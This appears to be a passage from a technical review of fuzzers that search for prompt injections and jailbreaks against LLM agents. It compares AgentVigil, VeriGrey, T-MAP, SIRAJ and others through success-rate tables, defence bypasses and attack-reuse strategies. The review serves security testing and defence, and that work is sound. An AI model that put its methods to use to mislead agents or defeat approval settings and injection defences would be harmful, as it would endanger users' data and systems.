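The multimodal benchmark VWA-adv includes attacks through images and through text, but Wang and colleagues used only the text cases. The agents processed images, and a planted sentence could override what an image showed. However, the fuzzer never altered an image. The 70% result therefore applies to text injections against agents that process images. It does not measure how well the same search would work on pixels or sound.

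In a final case study, they used an ordinary customer's account to plant the prompts in reviews on a shopping site. When the user asked for a screen protector with good reviews, the agent visited whatever web address the review named. The abstract calls this a real-world environment, but for ethical reasons the site was a local copy, built on software that real shops use.

### Transfer to other models

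An attacker who cannot query the target thousands of times might search on one model and use the results on another. The five selected prompts gave mixed results when Wang and colleagues tried this on the test cases:

| Benchmark and model | Handcrafted | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: o3-mini (searched) | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo: GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| AgentDojo: GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
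| AgentDojo: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| VWA-adv: GPT-4o (searched) | 44% | 59% |
| VWA-adv: GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% |
| VWA-adv: Gemini 2 Flash | 50% | 67% |
| VWA-adv: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The found prompts did worse than the handcrafted ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AgentDojo figures are small, about seven successes against 14, but the found prompts also did worse in the fuzzing cases on both benchmarks (3% against 12%, and 31% against 47%). After reading the prompts, Wang and colleagues suspected that Claude was more vulnerable to simple injections and that the search had produced elaborate ones, but they did not test this. The model's developer alone does not explain the result, since prompts tuned on o3-mini also did worse than the handcrafted ones on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model.

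To find templates that transfer between models, GPTFuzzer ran each new template on ChatGPT, Llama-2 and Vicuna, and kept it only if it worked on at least one question for all three. The best five templates together then succeeded on over 90% of new questions for Claude 2 and over 60% for GPT-4, neither of which was used in the search. This filter may partly explain the contrast with AgentVigil, although getting a chat model to produce forbidden text in 2023 was also easier than making an agent complete a particular action.

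Later work on agents gives less reason to expect attacks found on weaker models to work on stronger ones. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. A tester who wants to know how a strong model behaves has to search on that model.

### Defences, and searching again

Wang and colleagues also tried the prompts against simple defences. They had made the prompts on undefended agents, so this is transfer of another sort. On AgentDojo's fuzzing cases, with o3-mini, the rates were:

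| Defence | Handcrafted | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 71% |
| A classifier that looks for injections | 13% | 25% |
| Markers around everything the tools return | 36% | 49% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 21% | 12% |

For the last defence, the paper's figures contradict its description of AgentVigil as consistently ahead. On VWA-adv, the lead disappeared. With GPT-4o, the prompts AgentVigil found succeeded 27% to 33% of the time under three defences, and the handcrafted ones 27% to 34%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the prompts.

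They then reran the search on AgentDojo with the repeated-request defence switched on, and AgentVigil reached a 74% success rate. It had reached 71% with no defence, a difference that could be due to chance on 142 cases. The old prompts had managed only 12% against the same defence, so a developer who tested with them would have thought the agent well protected. An adaptive attack of this kind is the fairer test, and it needs no more information than the original search. However, it requires another full round of agent runs, and Wang and colleagues list the amount of computation among the method's main limitations.

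### Success rates from an earlier generation

All the models in these experiments are old. The o3-mini version dates from December 2024, and the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions are older. AgentVigil's lead narrowed on the next release of o3-mini, which was only a small update. AgentDojo's handcrafted prompts succeeded in about half of cases, up from 38%, while AgentVigil stayed just above 70%.

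Fixed prompts have since become much less effective. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeds in under 10% of cases on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. A search that adapts to its target still succeeds, at rates that vary with the model and the method. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker about ten attempts at each of 30 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 53.3% of them with GPT-5.1 and 40.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attacker had more information than success or failure alone, because it reused strategies from earlier attacks.

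## Search that watches which tools are called

VeriGrey, the grey-box fuzzer built by Zhang and colleagues, uses the agent's tool calls to choose which failed attacks to modify and retry. AgentVigil guides its search only by whether attacks succeed or fail.

### Why branch coverage says little about an agent

AFL's branch coverage works for ordinary programs because programmers tend to write separate branches for separate behaviours. An agent's choices, however, come mostly from the model's weights. If the picnic agent has a tool for reading files, the same lines of code receive a path, open the file and return the text whether the file contains the guest list or passwords. Branch coverage is therefore identical in both cases, even though only reading the passwords is a problem.

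*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searches MCP servers for flaws that an attacker could reach through an agent. Branch coverage does not show whether the agent picked the intended tool or whether the attacker's value reached the dangerous operation inside it, so a judge model scores each from 0 to 10. If the agent picks the wrong tool, the fuzzer rewrites the request. If it picks the right tool but the value does not reach the operation, the fuzzer keeps the request and changes the value. In a scan of 39,884 server repositories, this method confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

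### Tool sequences as coverage

VeriGrey wraps each tool in code that logs the tool's name and arguments before running it. The fuzzer starts with one standard injection prompt as a seed for each of the attacker's goals and records the resulting traces. It then picks a seed, makes variants of it, and runs the agent on the user's task with each variant planted in a tool's output. The fuzzer records successful variants as findings, keeps failed variants that yield a new trace as seeds, and drops the rest.

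A language model makes each variant by rewriting the failed prompt, using the trace from that attempt, so that the attacker's task seems a necessary part of the user's task.

The trace also determines how many variants a seed gets. It earns one for calling a tool that no earlier run had called, one for a new transition (a pair of consecutive calls) and one for a new sequence as a whole. Transitions correspond to the pairs of code blocks that AFL records. Suppose that every earlier run of the picnic agent read the calendar, got the weather and updated the calendar, in that order. Leaving arguments aside, four further runs that fail to achieve the attacker's goal would score as follows:

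| Calls in the new run | New tool | New transition | New sequence | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read calendar, get weather, update calendar | No | No | No | 0 |
| Read calendar, get weather | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Get weather, read calendar, update calendar | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Read calendar, get weather, send mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

This guides the search before any attack succeeds, but a new trace is not necessarily closer to the attacker's goal. The last run in the table gets the most variants even if the agent only mailed the user a harmless question. An agent can also make different tool calls on the same input, so a seed may get more variants because of calls that its wording did not cause.

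VeriGrey logs the arguments of each tool call, so reading the guest list and reading the passwords count as different calls, a distinction that branch coverage misses. But if the fuzzer compares arguments literally, two emails that differ by one word also count as different calls, and almost every run of an agent that writes a lot of free text will look new.

Developers can also use tool calls to measure how much of an agent their tests have exercised. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that the tests called, so one trivial call to a tool counts as much as a hundred varied ones. For systems of several agents, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) counts the agents that the tests reached, the links between agents and the tools they may or may not use, and the links through which one agent delegates work to another.

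Coverage is harder to express as a percentage for whole sequences of tool calls than for transitions between two tools. Ten tools allow 100 transitions but 100,000 sequences of five calls, most of which no sensible task would need. Huo and colleagues list trajectory-based coverage criteria among the open problems in agent testing.

### VeriGrey on AgentDojo

Zhang and colleagues ran 582 test campaigns on AgentDojo, one for each combination of 97 user tasks, two fuzzers and three models. A campaign kept the user's task fixed and pursued all the injection tasks in that environment, 8.7 on average. It ended after 100 runs of the agent, or earlier if every injection task had succeeded. That allows 11 or 12 runs per injection task. The rates below are the average share of injection tasks that succeeded at least once:

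| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

The model that ran the agent also wrote the variants, so Gemini's low rate may mean that it resists injections well, writes weak ones, or both. With Qwen, the search had less room to improve on the baseline, which already succeeded on every injection task in the Slack environment.

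Zhang and colleagues wrote their own black-box fuzzer, inspired by AgentVigil, as the baseline because AgentVigil's code was not public at the time. Their version keeps every new prompt and mutates each one once, while AgentVigil scores its seeds and returns to the promising ones. Their version also starts from a single standard template, while AgentVigil starts from a collection of known attacks that accounted for most of its gain on AgentDojo. Given these differences, the original AgentVigil might well have done better than the baseline.

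The two fuzzers also differ in how they rewrite prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of watching tool calls. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 by switching off one part of VeriGrey at a time. The difficulty levels are AgentDojo's, based on the number of steps and the sensitivity of the action:

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGrey | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |
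| Without tool feedback | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
| Without its special mutation | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
| Black-box baseline | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 37.7% |

Feedback raises the success rate by 11.1 points overall and by 21.7 points on hard tasks, where it doubles the rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it helps more on hard tasks because it favours prompts that lead to long sequences of calls, and hard tasks usually need more steps. The mutation adds more than the feedback does. The paper reports a gain of 25.8 points, though the rates in its table differ by 26.7.

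If the baseline is roughly VeriGrey without feedback or the mutation, feedback adds about 6 points on its own and 11 on top of the mutation. Most of the 33-point gain therefore comes from better rewriting. A black-box tester could also use much of this rewriting, which mainly requires a good guess at the user's task.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the search with defences switched on, using GPT-4.1 and 31 of the user tasks. The "user tasks completed" column shows how well the agent worked when nobody attacked it:

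| Defence | Baseline | VeriGrey | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 17.4% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Markers around everything the tools return | 36.4% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| A classifier that looks for injections | 5.2% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| A list of permitted tools, drawn up before the run | 12.8% | 17.4% | 81.7% |

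Repeating the request looks like a strong defence against the baseline but a very weak one against VeriGrey. The list of permitted tools gives the best protection relative to its overhead. It blocks calls to any other tool even when the model follows the injected instructions, but an attack that needs only permitted tools can still succeed.

### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Two case studies tested VeriGrey on widely used agents. In Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten attack goals and the baseline achieved six. Of the five harder goals, VeriGrey achieved four and the baseline one. When a list of permitted tools was added as a defence, VeriGrey achieved five of the ten goals and the baseline three. The baseline had missed one of those three without the defence, so chance clearly affects results from ten goals.

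The other agent was OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users extend by installing skills, which are packages of instructions and code. Zhang and colleagues took ten skills from its public registry that security scanners had flagged. In their original form, only one of the ten led OpenClaw to carry out the malicious behaviour. With up to 20 runs per skill, VeriGrey found a working variant of all ten when OpenClaw ran on Kimi-K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. Resistance to known malicious skills was therefore a poor guide to resistance to rewritten ones, even in models newer than those in the AgentDojo tests. This study had no black-box baseline, so its results cannot show how much the tool feedback helped.

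### Following data to a dangerous operation

VeriGrey rewards any new sequence of tool calls. A tester who can read the agent's code can instead aim the search at particular operations. In security research, a source is a place where untrusted data enters a program, such as a web page, and a sink is an operation that can do damage when given bad input, such as running a command or querying a database. A source-to-sink flaw lets data travel from one to the other without adequate checks.

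Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, built a fuzzer called TrustProbe that treats installed skills as the source. It reads the agent's code to find possible paths to a sink, then gives each test skill a score for how far it got. With the default settings, the score is

F = σ + 10/(1 + d) − π.

Here σ is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the skill exercises the targeted part of the agent, and d is the number of steps left in the function-call chain between the run and the sink. The penalty π grows each time the fuzzer selects the same seed or path. A run that reaches the sink gets 10 points for distance, one that stops one step short gets 5, and one that stops four steps short gets 2.

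TrustProbe counts a flaw only when a unique marker from the skill appears in the arguments of the dangerous operation and a harmless stand-in for the attack has a visible effect. It found 104 such flaws in 11 open-source agents. The initial test skills exposed 75 of them, so most of the flaws needed only a plausible first attempt. Mutation added the other 29, but it found only about nine when the fuzzer chose seeds at random instead of by score, so feedback mattered a good deal at that stage.

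Running the agent is essential here. On the four agents written in Python, 328 of the 333 reports from a tool that only analysed code were false alarms. In TrustProbe's own runs, the agent reached 73.4% of the suspected paths, but only 6.6% let the skill's author control the dangerous operation.

Most of the flaws also seemed to depend on how the text reached the agent. When the testers pasted the same instructions into an ordinary user message, only 33 of the 104 flaws reappeared. Some agents tell the model to follow installed skills, which may explain part of the drop. But the 104 flaws all came from runs that had succeeded, so some would probably not have reappeared on a second try even with the instructions installed as a skill.

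Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, look for flaws that span several tools. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they run a stranger's code on the user's machine. ChainFuzzer looks for such chains in four stages:

1. It finds tools whose inputs can reach a dangerous operation.
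2. It works backwards to tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model discards chains that no realistic task would need.
3. It writes a request meant to make the agent follow the chain, compares the trace with the intended one and repairs the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row.
4. It introduces a test payload through the user's message or outside content and checks what happens at the sink. If the model blocks the payload, ChainFuzzer varies its form.

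Unlike VeriGrey, the third stage uses the trace to measure how far the agent strayed from one chosen sequence. On a sample of 200 chains, repairing the requests raised the share of runs that followed the intended chain from 27.05% to 95.45%.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agent applications running GPT-5.1. They found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of them, and 302 of these vulnerabilities (82.74%) needed several tools. A malicious user could trigger 225, and outside content could trigger 140. The user-triggered vulnerabilities matter most when the agent runs on someone else's server, since users who trick an agent on their own computer mainly endanger themselves.

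The applications contained only 199 tools with a reachable dangerous operation, so some of the 365 vulnerabilities must end in the same tool, and one repair may remove several. The oracles differ in strictness. The 121 command-injection cases counted once the payload reached the function that runs commands, but for injected code the tester also had to observe an effect.

### Testing the tools without the model

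In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) run their tests without the model, whereas ChainFuzzer still has to get the model to make the right calls. They first examine the orchestrator, the software that turns a model's output into tool calls. In six orchestration frameworks, they got it to execute a call that the model had only repeated as text. Since a correctly formed call may be text the model was only repeating, they argue that tools should treat every argument as potentially hostile.

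ToFu calls each tool directly with varied arguments. The target is now ordinary code, so code coverage can again guide the search. Crashes are still a poor oracle, so ToFu derives its rules from the descriptions that tools supply to the model. For example, a schema may define an argument only as text, while the description specifies that it names a file in the user's workspace. The tool should then refuse files outside that workspace.

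A language model reads the tool's description, selects from 74 prepared checks and writes the first test inputs. It also specifies how the tool should respond to a forbidden input, but it does not judge the runs. Selecting checks prevents many false alarms. When Ananto and colleagues applied every check to every tool, the number of reports more than doubled, and over 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false.

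ToFu tested 273 MCP servers with 3,405 tools and reported 508 candidate bugs. Manual review removed 103 that were not vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates, leaving 253 bugs in 118 servers. In 173 of these, the tool returned part of its input unescaped or copied it raw into a log, and the harm depends on what later reads that text. Another 64 let the caller reach files outside the permitted folder. Only three let the caller inject commands, so the typical ToFu bug is probably less severe than the typical ChainFuzzer bug.

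ToFu found 231 of the 253 bugs with one minute of fuzzing per tool. Three repeated runs produced between 427 and 436 candidates each, but only 342 appeared in all three. ToFu tests one call at a time, so it will miss flaws that arise only when one tool's output becomes another's input.

### Faults in the model's decisions and faults in the code

VeriGrey's successes on AgentDojo mostly come from faults in the model's decisions, which is why they vary so much between models. An example of such a fault is the picnic agent writing "bring lemonade" in the calendar because the invitation told it to, even though the calendar tool works correctly. ToFu's bugs are in the tools' code, so replacing the model will not remove them, as when a tool changes a neighbour's calendar because it never checks who owns the entry.

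The flaws that ChainFuzzer and TrustProbe find usually involve both the model, which passes untrusted text along, and the code, which lets that text reach a dangerous operation unchecked. Wu and colleagues recommend fixing the code, because prompt wording is not a reliable control. For example, a tool that runs commands could accept only a fixed set, and the software could track values from outside and keep them away from dangerous operations.

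Such checks work less well when the harmful call looks like a legitimate one. A mail tool can confirm that an address is valid, but not that the user wanted to write to it. Tracking where the address came from helps only partly, because users often ask agents to write to an address found in an email or on a web page.

Researchers also differ on what counts as a vulnerability. Sun and colleagues say that a tool designed to run commands is not vulnerable merely because it runs them. Yet when Ananto and colleagues tried VIPER-MCP on their 273 servers, four of its confirmed exploits were in tools meant to run whatever code or commands the caller supplies. ChainFuzzer's opening example also ends in such a tool. These differences make vulnerability counts from different fuzzers hard to compare.

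Branch coverage is still a sensible measure for the software around the model. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten popular agents, focusing on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and passes it on. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and caught 34% of the faults that the researchers had planted there. A test generator aimed at the same code found 122 real bugs, 69 of which developers have confirmed.

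Faults of this kind can defeat the safeguards meant to catch a misled model. Of the flaws TrustProbe found, 89 were retested with the agents' strictest usable approval settings, and 31 still worked. Some operations ran by a route that bypassed the approval settings, and others were not covered by them.

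## Search that reuses earlier successes

An attack record stores a successful attack and its tool-call trace to guide later searches. AgentVigil and VeriGrey already keep prompts as seeds during a search. A fuller record can also help with a different attack goal, or in a search months later on another agent.

### What a record can hold

Suppose a tester finds a wording of the picnic invitation that gets "bring lemonade" into the calendar. A full record would contain the wording, the agent's tool calls, the outcome and a diagnosis, such as that the agent found the right entry because the wording included the picnic's date.

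The fuzzer can make variants of a successful attack's wording, as GPTFuzzer does. An attacker model can also imitate the record of that attack when writing one for another goal, such as "bring a blanket". With enough records, the tester can count how often each step works. The count must include failed runs, because a step that appears in ten successes may also appear in ninety failures.

Some systems store lessons instead of, or alongside, attacks. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang and colleagues keep a library of strategies, each with a note on its scope. They widen the scope when a strategy succeeds outside it and narrow it after repeated failures. If no existing strategy explains a success, they add a new one. *SIR* (2026), which attacks agents that operate a computer through its screen, derives plain-language principles from failed runs and applies them to other tasks. It states that learning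 from failure is not new. The attacker in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) looks up earlier successes and common failures by type of risk, goal and what the attacker can tamper with.

### A grid of best attacks

*T-MAP*, which searches for jailbreaks that lead to harmful tool calls, stores its records in a grid. The idea comes from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. MAP-Elites sorts solutions by features that the user has chosen and keeps the best one for each combination of features, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns only the single best solution overall.

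*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied this to text jailbreaks, using the type of harm and the style of attack as features. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that this should work because a prompt that succeeds for one type of harm often needs only small changes to succeed for another.

*T-MAP* uses eight risk categories, such as data leaks and property loss, and eight styles, such as role-play and appeals to authority. Each of the 64 cells holds the best prompt so far and its trajectory. A model first fills every cell with a prompt based on the category, the style and the tool schemas. The search then repeats these steps:

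1. Pick a parent cell from those with successful attacks, and a target cell at random from the whole grid.
2. Have an analyst model read both trajectories and note why the parent succeeded and why the target's current prompt failed.
3. Have a mutator model write a new prompt for the target cell from these notes and from counts of which tool calls have worked.
4. Run the agent on the new prompt and have a judge model rate the trajectory, from refused to fully realised harm. The new prompt replaces the old one if it rates higher. In a tie, the judge compares the two trajectories.
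5. Add the outcome of each pair of consecutive calls to the counts.

The second step is cross-diagnosis. In a harmless version, a tester wants requests in various styles that get various items into the picnic entry. A checklist asking for lemonade works, but a chatty request for a blanket fails. The analyst notes that the checklist gave the picnic's date, while the chatty request left the agent with two picnics to choose from. The mutator then writes a chatty request for a blanket that includes the date.

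### Counting which steps work

The counts form a tool-call graph. Each tool is a node, with one more node for the end of the run, and an arrow joins any two tools that the agent called in succession. Each arrow carries the number of times the transition succeeded, the number of times it failed, and the reasons. After a few runs, part of the picnic agent's graph might look like this:

| Transition | Succeeded | Failed | Recorded reason |
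|---|---|---|---|
| Get weather → read calendar | 8 | 0 | The lookup needs only the word "picnic" |
| Read calendar → update calendar | 7 | 1 | The lookup returns the entry's identifier |
| Get weather → update calendar | 2 | 6 | The agent often had no identifier yet |

Updating the calendar worked in 88% of tries when the agent had just read the calendar, compared with 25% when it had just gotten the weather. The mutator would therefore write a request that leads the agent to look up the entry just before changing it.

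VeriGrey also looks at pairs of consecutive calls, but it rewards new transitions, whereas this graph favours transitions that have worked. The counts alone can mislead, because a graph of pairs does not record what happened two calls earlier. In the two runs where the third transition succeeded, the agent had read the calendar before getting the weather, so it already had the identifier. The mutator has to get this information from the stored reasons.

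### What trajectory analysis adds

*T-MAP* tested an agent running on GPT-5-mini with five MCP servers: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. Each repeated search ran 300 prompts per server. The rates are averages over the five servers for the best prompt in each cell:

| Search | Refused | Harm realised |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell, no search | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Repeated independent prompts | 63.1% | 10.0% |
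| Refinement within one cell | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Evolution without trajectory analysis | 23.1% | 32.5% |
| *T-MAP* | 12.5% | 57.8% |

Refinement within one cell uses only the trajectories of the prompt it is improving. Plain evolution ignores trajectories and borrows prompts from successful cells, and it realised harm about twice as often as refinement. *T-MAP* combines the two approaches, and its gain over plain evolution ranged from 7.8 points with code execution to 36 points with Slack and Gmail. The searches ran the same number of prompts on the agent, but *T-MAP* also makes extra model calls to diagnose trajectories and update the graph, so its searches take more compute.

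Removing the tool-call graph alone lowered realised harm from 58.4% to 45.7% and raised the share of runs that ended in errors from 11.0% to 20.1%. Removing only cross-diagnosis lowered realised harm to 49.8% and raised refusals from 11.9% to 15.6%. So the graph mainly helps the mutator write requests that the agent can carry out, and the diagnosis mainly helps the mutator avoid refusals.

Neither test removed the grid. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did remove it in *OpenART Arena*, but in a different kind of search, which keeps the task fixed and changes the files, tools and memory around the agent. Without the archive of best attacks, the success rate fell from 94.7% to 90.8%. The loss is modest, and it was measured on one target model that the search defeated nearly every time even without the archive.

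### Are the attacks really different?

*T-MAP* counts the distinct sequences of tool calls among the realised attacks, because a search could fill the grid by presenting one sequence in many styles. Its search averaged 21.8 distinct sequences per server, compared with 12.8 for plain evolution and 9.2 for refinement within one cell. Its prompts were also more varied than those from plain evolution, with less overlap in wording (0.25 against 0.45) and slightly less in meaning (0.47 against 0.52).

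The larger number of distinct sequences mostly reflects the larger number of successes. A rate of 57.8% means about 37 realised attacks among 64 cells, and 32.5% means about 21, so both searches found about six distinct sequences for every ten realised attacks. Refinement within one cell found about nine for every ten, although repeats are less likely among only ten successes. Borrowing across cells finds many more working attacks, but many of them make the agent do the same thing.

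Trajectory analysis had a clearer benefit when an attack had to cross from one server to another, for example from a browser to a file system. In three such set-ups, 46.3% of the distinct sequences crossed servers with trajectory analysis, compared with 14% to 23% with the other methods.

### Other targets, and one model in three roles

*T-MAP* repeated the search on nine target models with the code-execution server, and its attacks realised harm more often than those from plain evolution on all nine. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused relatively often, while Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were easier to attack. Attacks found on GPT-5.2 also worked on most of the other models, and best on GPT-OSS-120B from the same developer. This transfer test counted an attack as a success if it worked at least once in five runs.

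A single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, served as mutator, analyst and judge. This weakens the design because the search keeps whatever the judge rates highly. If the judge overrates some kind of attack, that kind will accumulate in the grid, and the published rate will come from the same judge.

*T-MAP* compared the judge's ratings of 96 trajectories with those of other raters. The correlation was 0.83 with people and 0.89 to 0.97 with three other models. A high correlation shows that the raters ordered the trajectories similarly, but they may still have used different thresholds for "realised". The sample was also balanced across the four levels, so it does not show how often the judge errs on the mix of attacks that the search finally kept.

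### SIRAJ: learning from failed attempts, then from successes

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for variety from the search for success. A model first lists specific harms that a given agent could cause, then writes several tests for each harm, reading its earlier tests to avoid repeating them. This produced an average of 28.4 distinct tool-call sequences per agent and risk category, compared with 18.3 when the model could not see its earlier tests.

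Many of these tests are blunt, and the agent refuses them. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, then rewrites each refused test up to three times. Zhou and colleagues varied what it could read about its earlier attempts. The table gives the share of initially refused tests that succeeded within three rewrites:

| What the rewriting model reads | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original test | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
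| Its earlier attempts | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Its earlier attempts and the agent's trajectories | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

Including the trajectories added 5 to 8 points over using the text of the attempts alone. *T-MAP* imitated this kind of refinement as a baseline, which realised harm in only 15.6% of cells. The two results are not comparable, because the baseline used a different attacker model, different tools and a stricter definition of success.

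SIRAJ reuses successes at a later stage, to train a cheaper attacker. Zhou and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that is slow and expensive to run, against 200 made-up agents and collected 1,950 successful attempts. They trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to imitate those attempts, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

The training examples included short, structured reasoning about what the test was for, why earlier attempts had failed, which strategies to try and how to apply them. Against GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 25.9% of refused tests before training. Training it to imitate only the final attacks raised this to 37.3%, and training it to imitate the reasoning as well added nearly as much again, to reach 48.2%. Reinforcement learning brought Qwen3-8B to 49.7%, about level with the 50.3% that DeepSeek-R1 reached using the same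 reasoning structure, and Qwen3-8B wrote about a third as much text.

On agents whose tools never appeared in the training data, the small model did worse than DeepSeek-R1 but still 18.7 points better than before training. The agents were also simulated, with simpler data than a real mailbox or code base.

### Stored attacks on new tasks

A record is worth keeping only if it helps on new tasks. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, tested this with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each running on three models. They let several methods search on one set of tasks, froze each method's stored records, and then allowed one attack on each new task. Their own method stores explanations of why an attack works, including what condition the attack depends on and what evidence would refute the explanation.

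A picnic version might read: the agent changes an entry if the request claims to come from its owner, provided that nothing else checks ownership. A run in which the agent verified the owner would count against it. The method keeps an explanation only if it leads to at least one successful attack and has at least three confirmations, and if

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

Three confirmations in four tests give 4/6 (0.67) and pass, while three in five give 4/7 (0.57) and fail. The rule keeps a single lucky success out of the store.

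The benchmarks differ in who attacks. In AgentHazard the attacker is the user, in AgentDyn it is a third party who plants instructions, and DTap includes both. These are average success rates over the two agents and three models:

| What the attack was built from | AgentHazard | AgentDyn | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid from *T-MAP*'s method | 60.2% | 3.3% | 32.1% |
| The benchmark's published attacks | 60.0% | 8.0% | 42.9% |
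| Stored explanations | 76.1% | 22.6% | 42.2% |

The grid did worse than the attacks that came with the benchmarks on two of the three benchmarks, and no better on the third. *T-MAP* designed it for user requests, which may explain the poor result on planted instructions. None of the other stored attacks, strategies or programs did much better. The best of them averaged 32.8% across all settings, compared with 47.0% for explanations and 37.0% for the published attacks.

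Part of the lead comes from a stronger attacker model. Mao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as attackers for their own method, but Qwen-3.7-Max for most of the others. When they switched their method to Qwen for one target, it tied with the best competitor on AgentHazard and led by one point on DTap. It kept a clear lead only on AgentDyn, with 33.9% against 23.2%.

They also found that success during the search is a poor predictor of success in later reuse. One part of their system checks the stored explanations for weak ones every ten rounds. In one setting, removing this part lowered success during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new tasks by 17.8 points.

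### The pull of known weaknesses

Attacks that stay close to earlier successes are more likely to succeed. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, with success as the only reward. Attacks whose nearest match from the previous round had succeeded were 10 to 14 points more likely to succeed than others.

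Reusing earlier successes makes the attacks less varied. Tava measured how far apart in meaning the attacks on the same request were, as a share of the distance before training. After 12 rounds, the attacks kept 50% of their original spread when the target model stayed fixed and 89% when it also trained on the attacks. By round 24 the figures were 52% and 55%, so retraining the target had only delayed the narrowing. Testing one unchanging agent is closer to the fixed-target case.

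In the run with a changing target, 83% to 88% of the late attacks began with the same four words, and these succeeded about 62% of the time. The attacker had nearly stopped using other openings, even though attacks that began differently still succeeded 52% of the time.

Each set-up had a single run, and the targets were chat models without tools. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), however, reports three more runs in which attacks kept only 61% to 63% of their spread, while success on the first attempt rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. A tester who tracked only the success rate would have missed the loss of spread.

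Records can also steer a search away from attacks already tried. *AgenticRed* (2026) favours attacks that differ in meaning from its stored successes, and skips prompts that have already failed. *CoFiBreak* (2026) adds a reward for variety when training an attacker for multi-turn jailbreaks, and finds 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest competing method. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), rewarding variety slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of test but raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, it also made training collapse.

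A grid protects variety in another way, because the search keeps returning to cells where it has had no success. But it protects only the kinds of variety its designer thought of. *Rainbow Teaming* lists as limitations that its categories are fixed and that keeping one prompt per cell caps the number of attacks. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removes the cap by keeping every good prompt in a cell, but leaves the categories fixed.

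*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between one model that looks for new weaknesses and another that confirms and extends known ones. Together, the models found 96 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 81 and 24 for each alone, and 52.4% of their tests succeeded, a higher rate than either achieved alone. Each model can propose up to eight tests per round, so the pair may have run more tests than either did alone.

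The target was Gemini 3.7 Flash, on which VeriGrey succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests. VeriGrey had to use the benchmark's fixed tasks and goals, whereas ASPIRE also writes the user's request and chooses the harm. Much of the difference may therefore come from ASPIRE being able to choose easier tests.

ASPIRE also keeps a map of routes from untrusted content to harmful actions, and marks each step as untested, supported, blocked, conditional or saturated. The search has already explored a saturated route enough, so a success there leads it to try other routes. ASPIRE saves advice on how to search, such as when to give up on a route, for use in later searches, because He and colleagues think concrete attacks often transfer poorly from one agent to another. This advice raised success rates by about seven points on average. When the advice conflicts with the current agent's behavior, the search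 gives it less weight or ignores it.

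## Attack records and tool chains in image-generating agents

In some image-generating agents, a language model reads the user's description, plans the picture and calls a series of tools that draw a first version, add objects or change details. *OrchJail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks such agents with a fuzzer that stores its successful attacks and has a language model explain each one. The attacker is the user, and the unsafe action is making a picture that the agent's rules forbid.

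### How an image agent builds a picture

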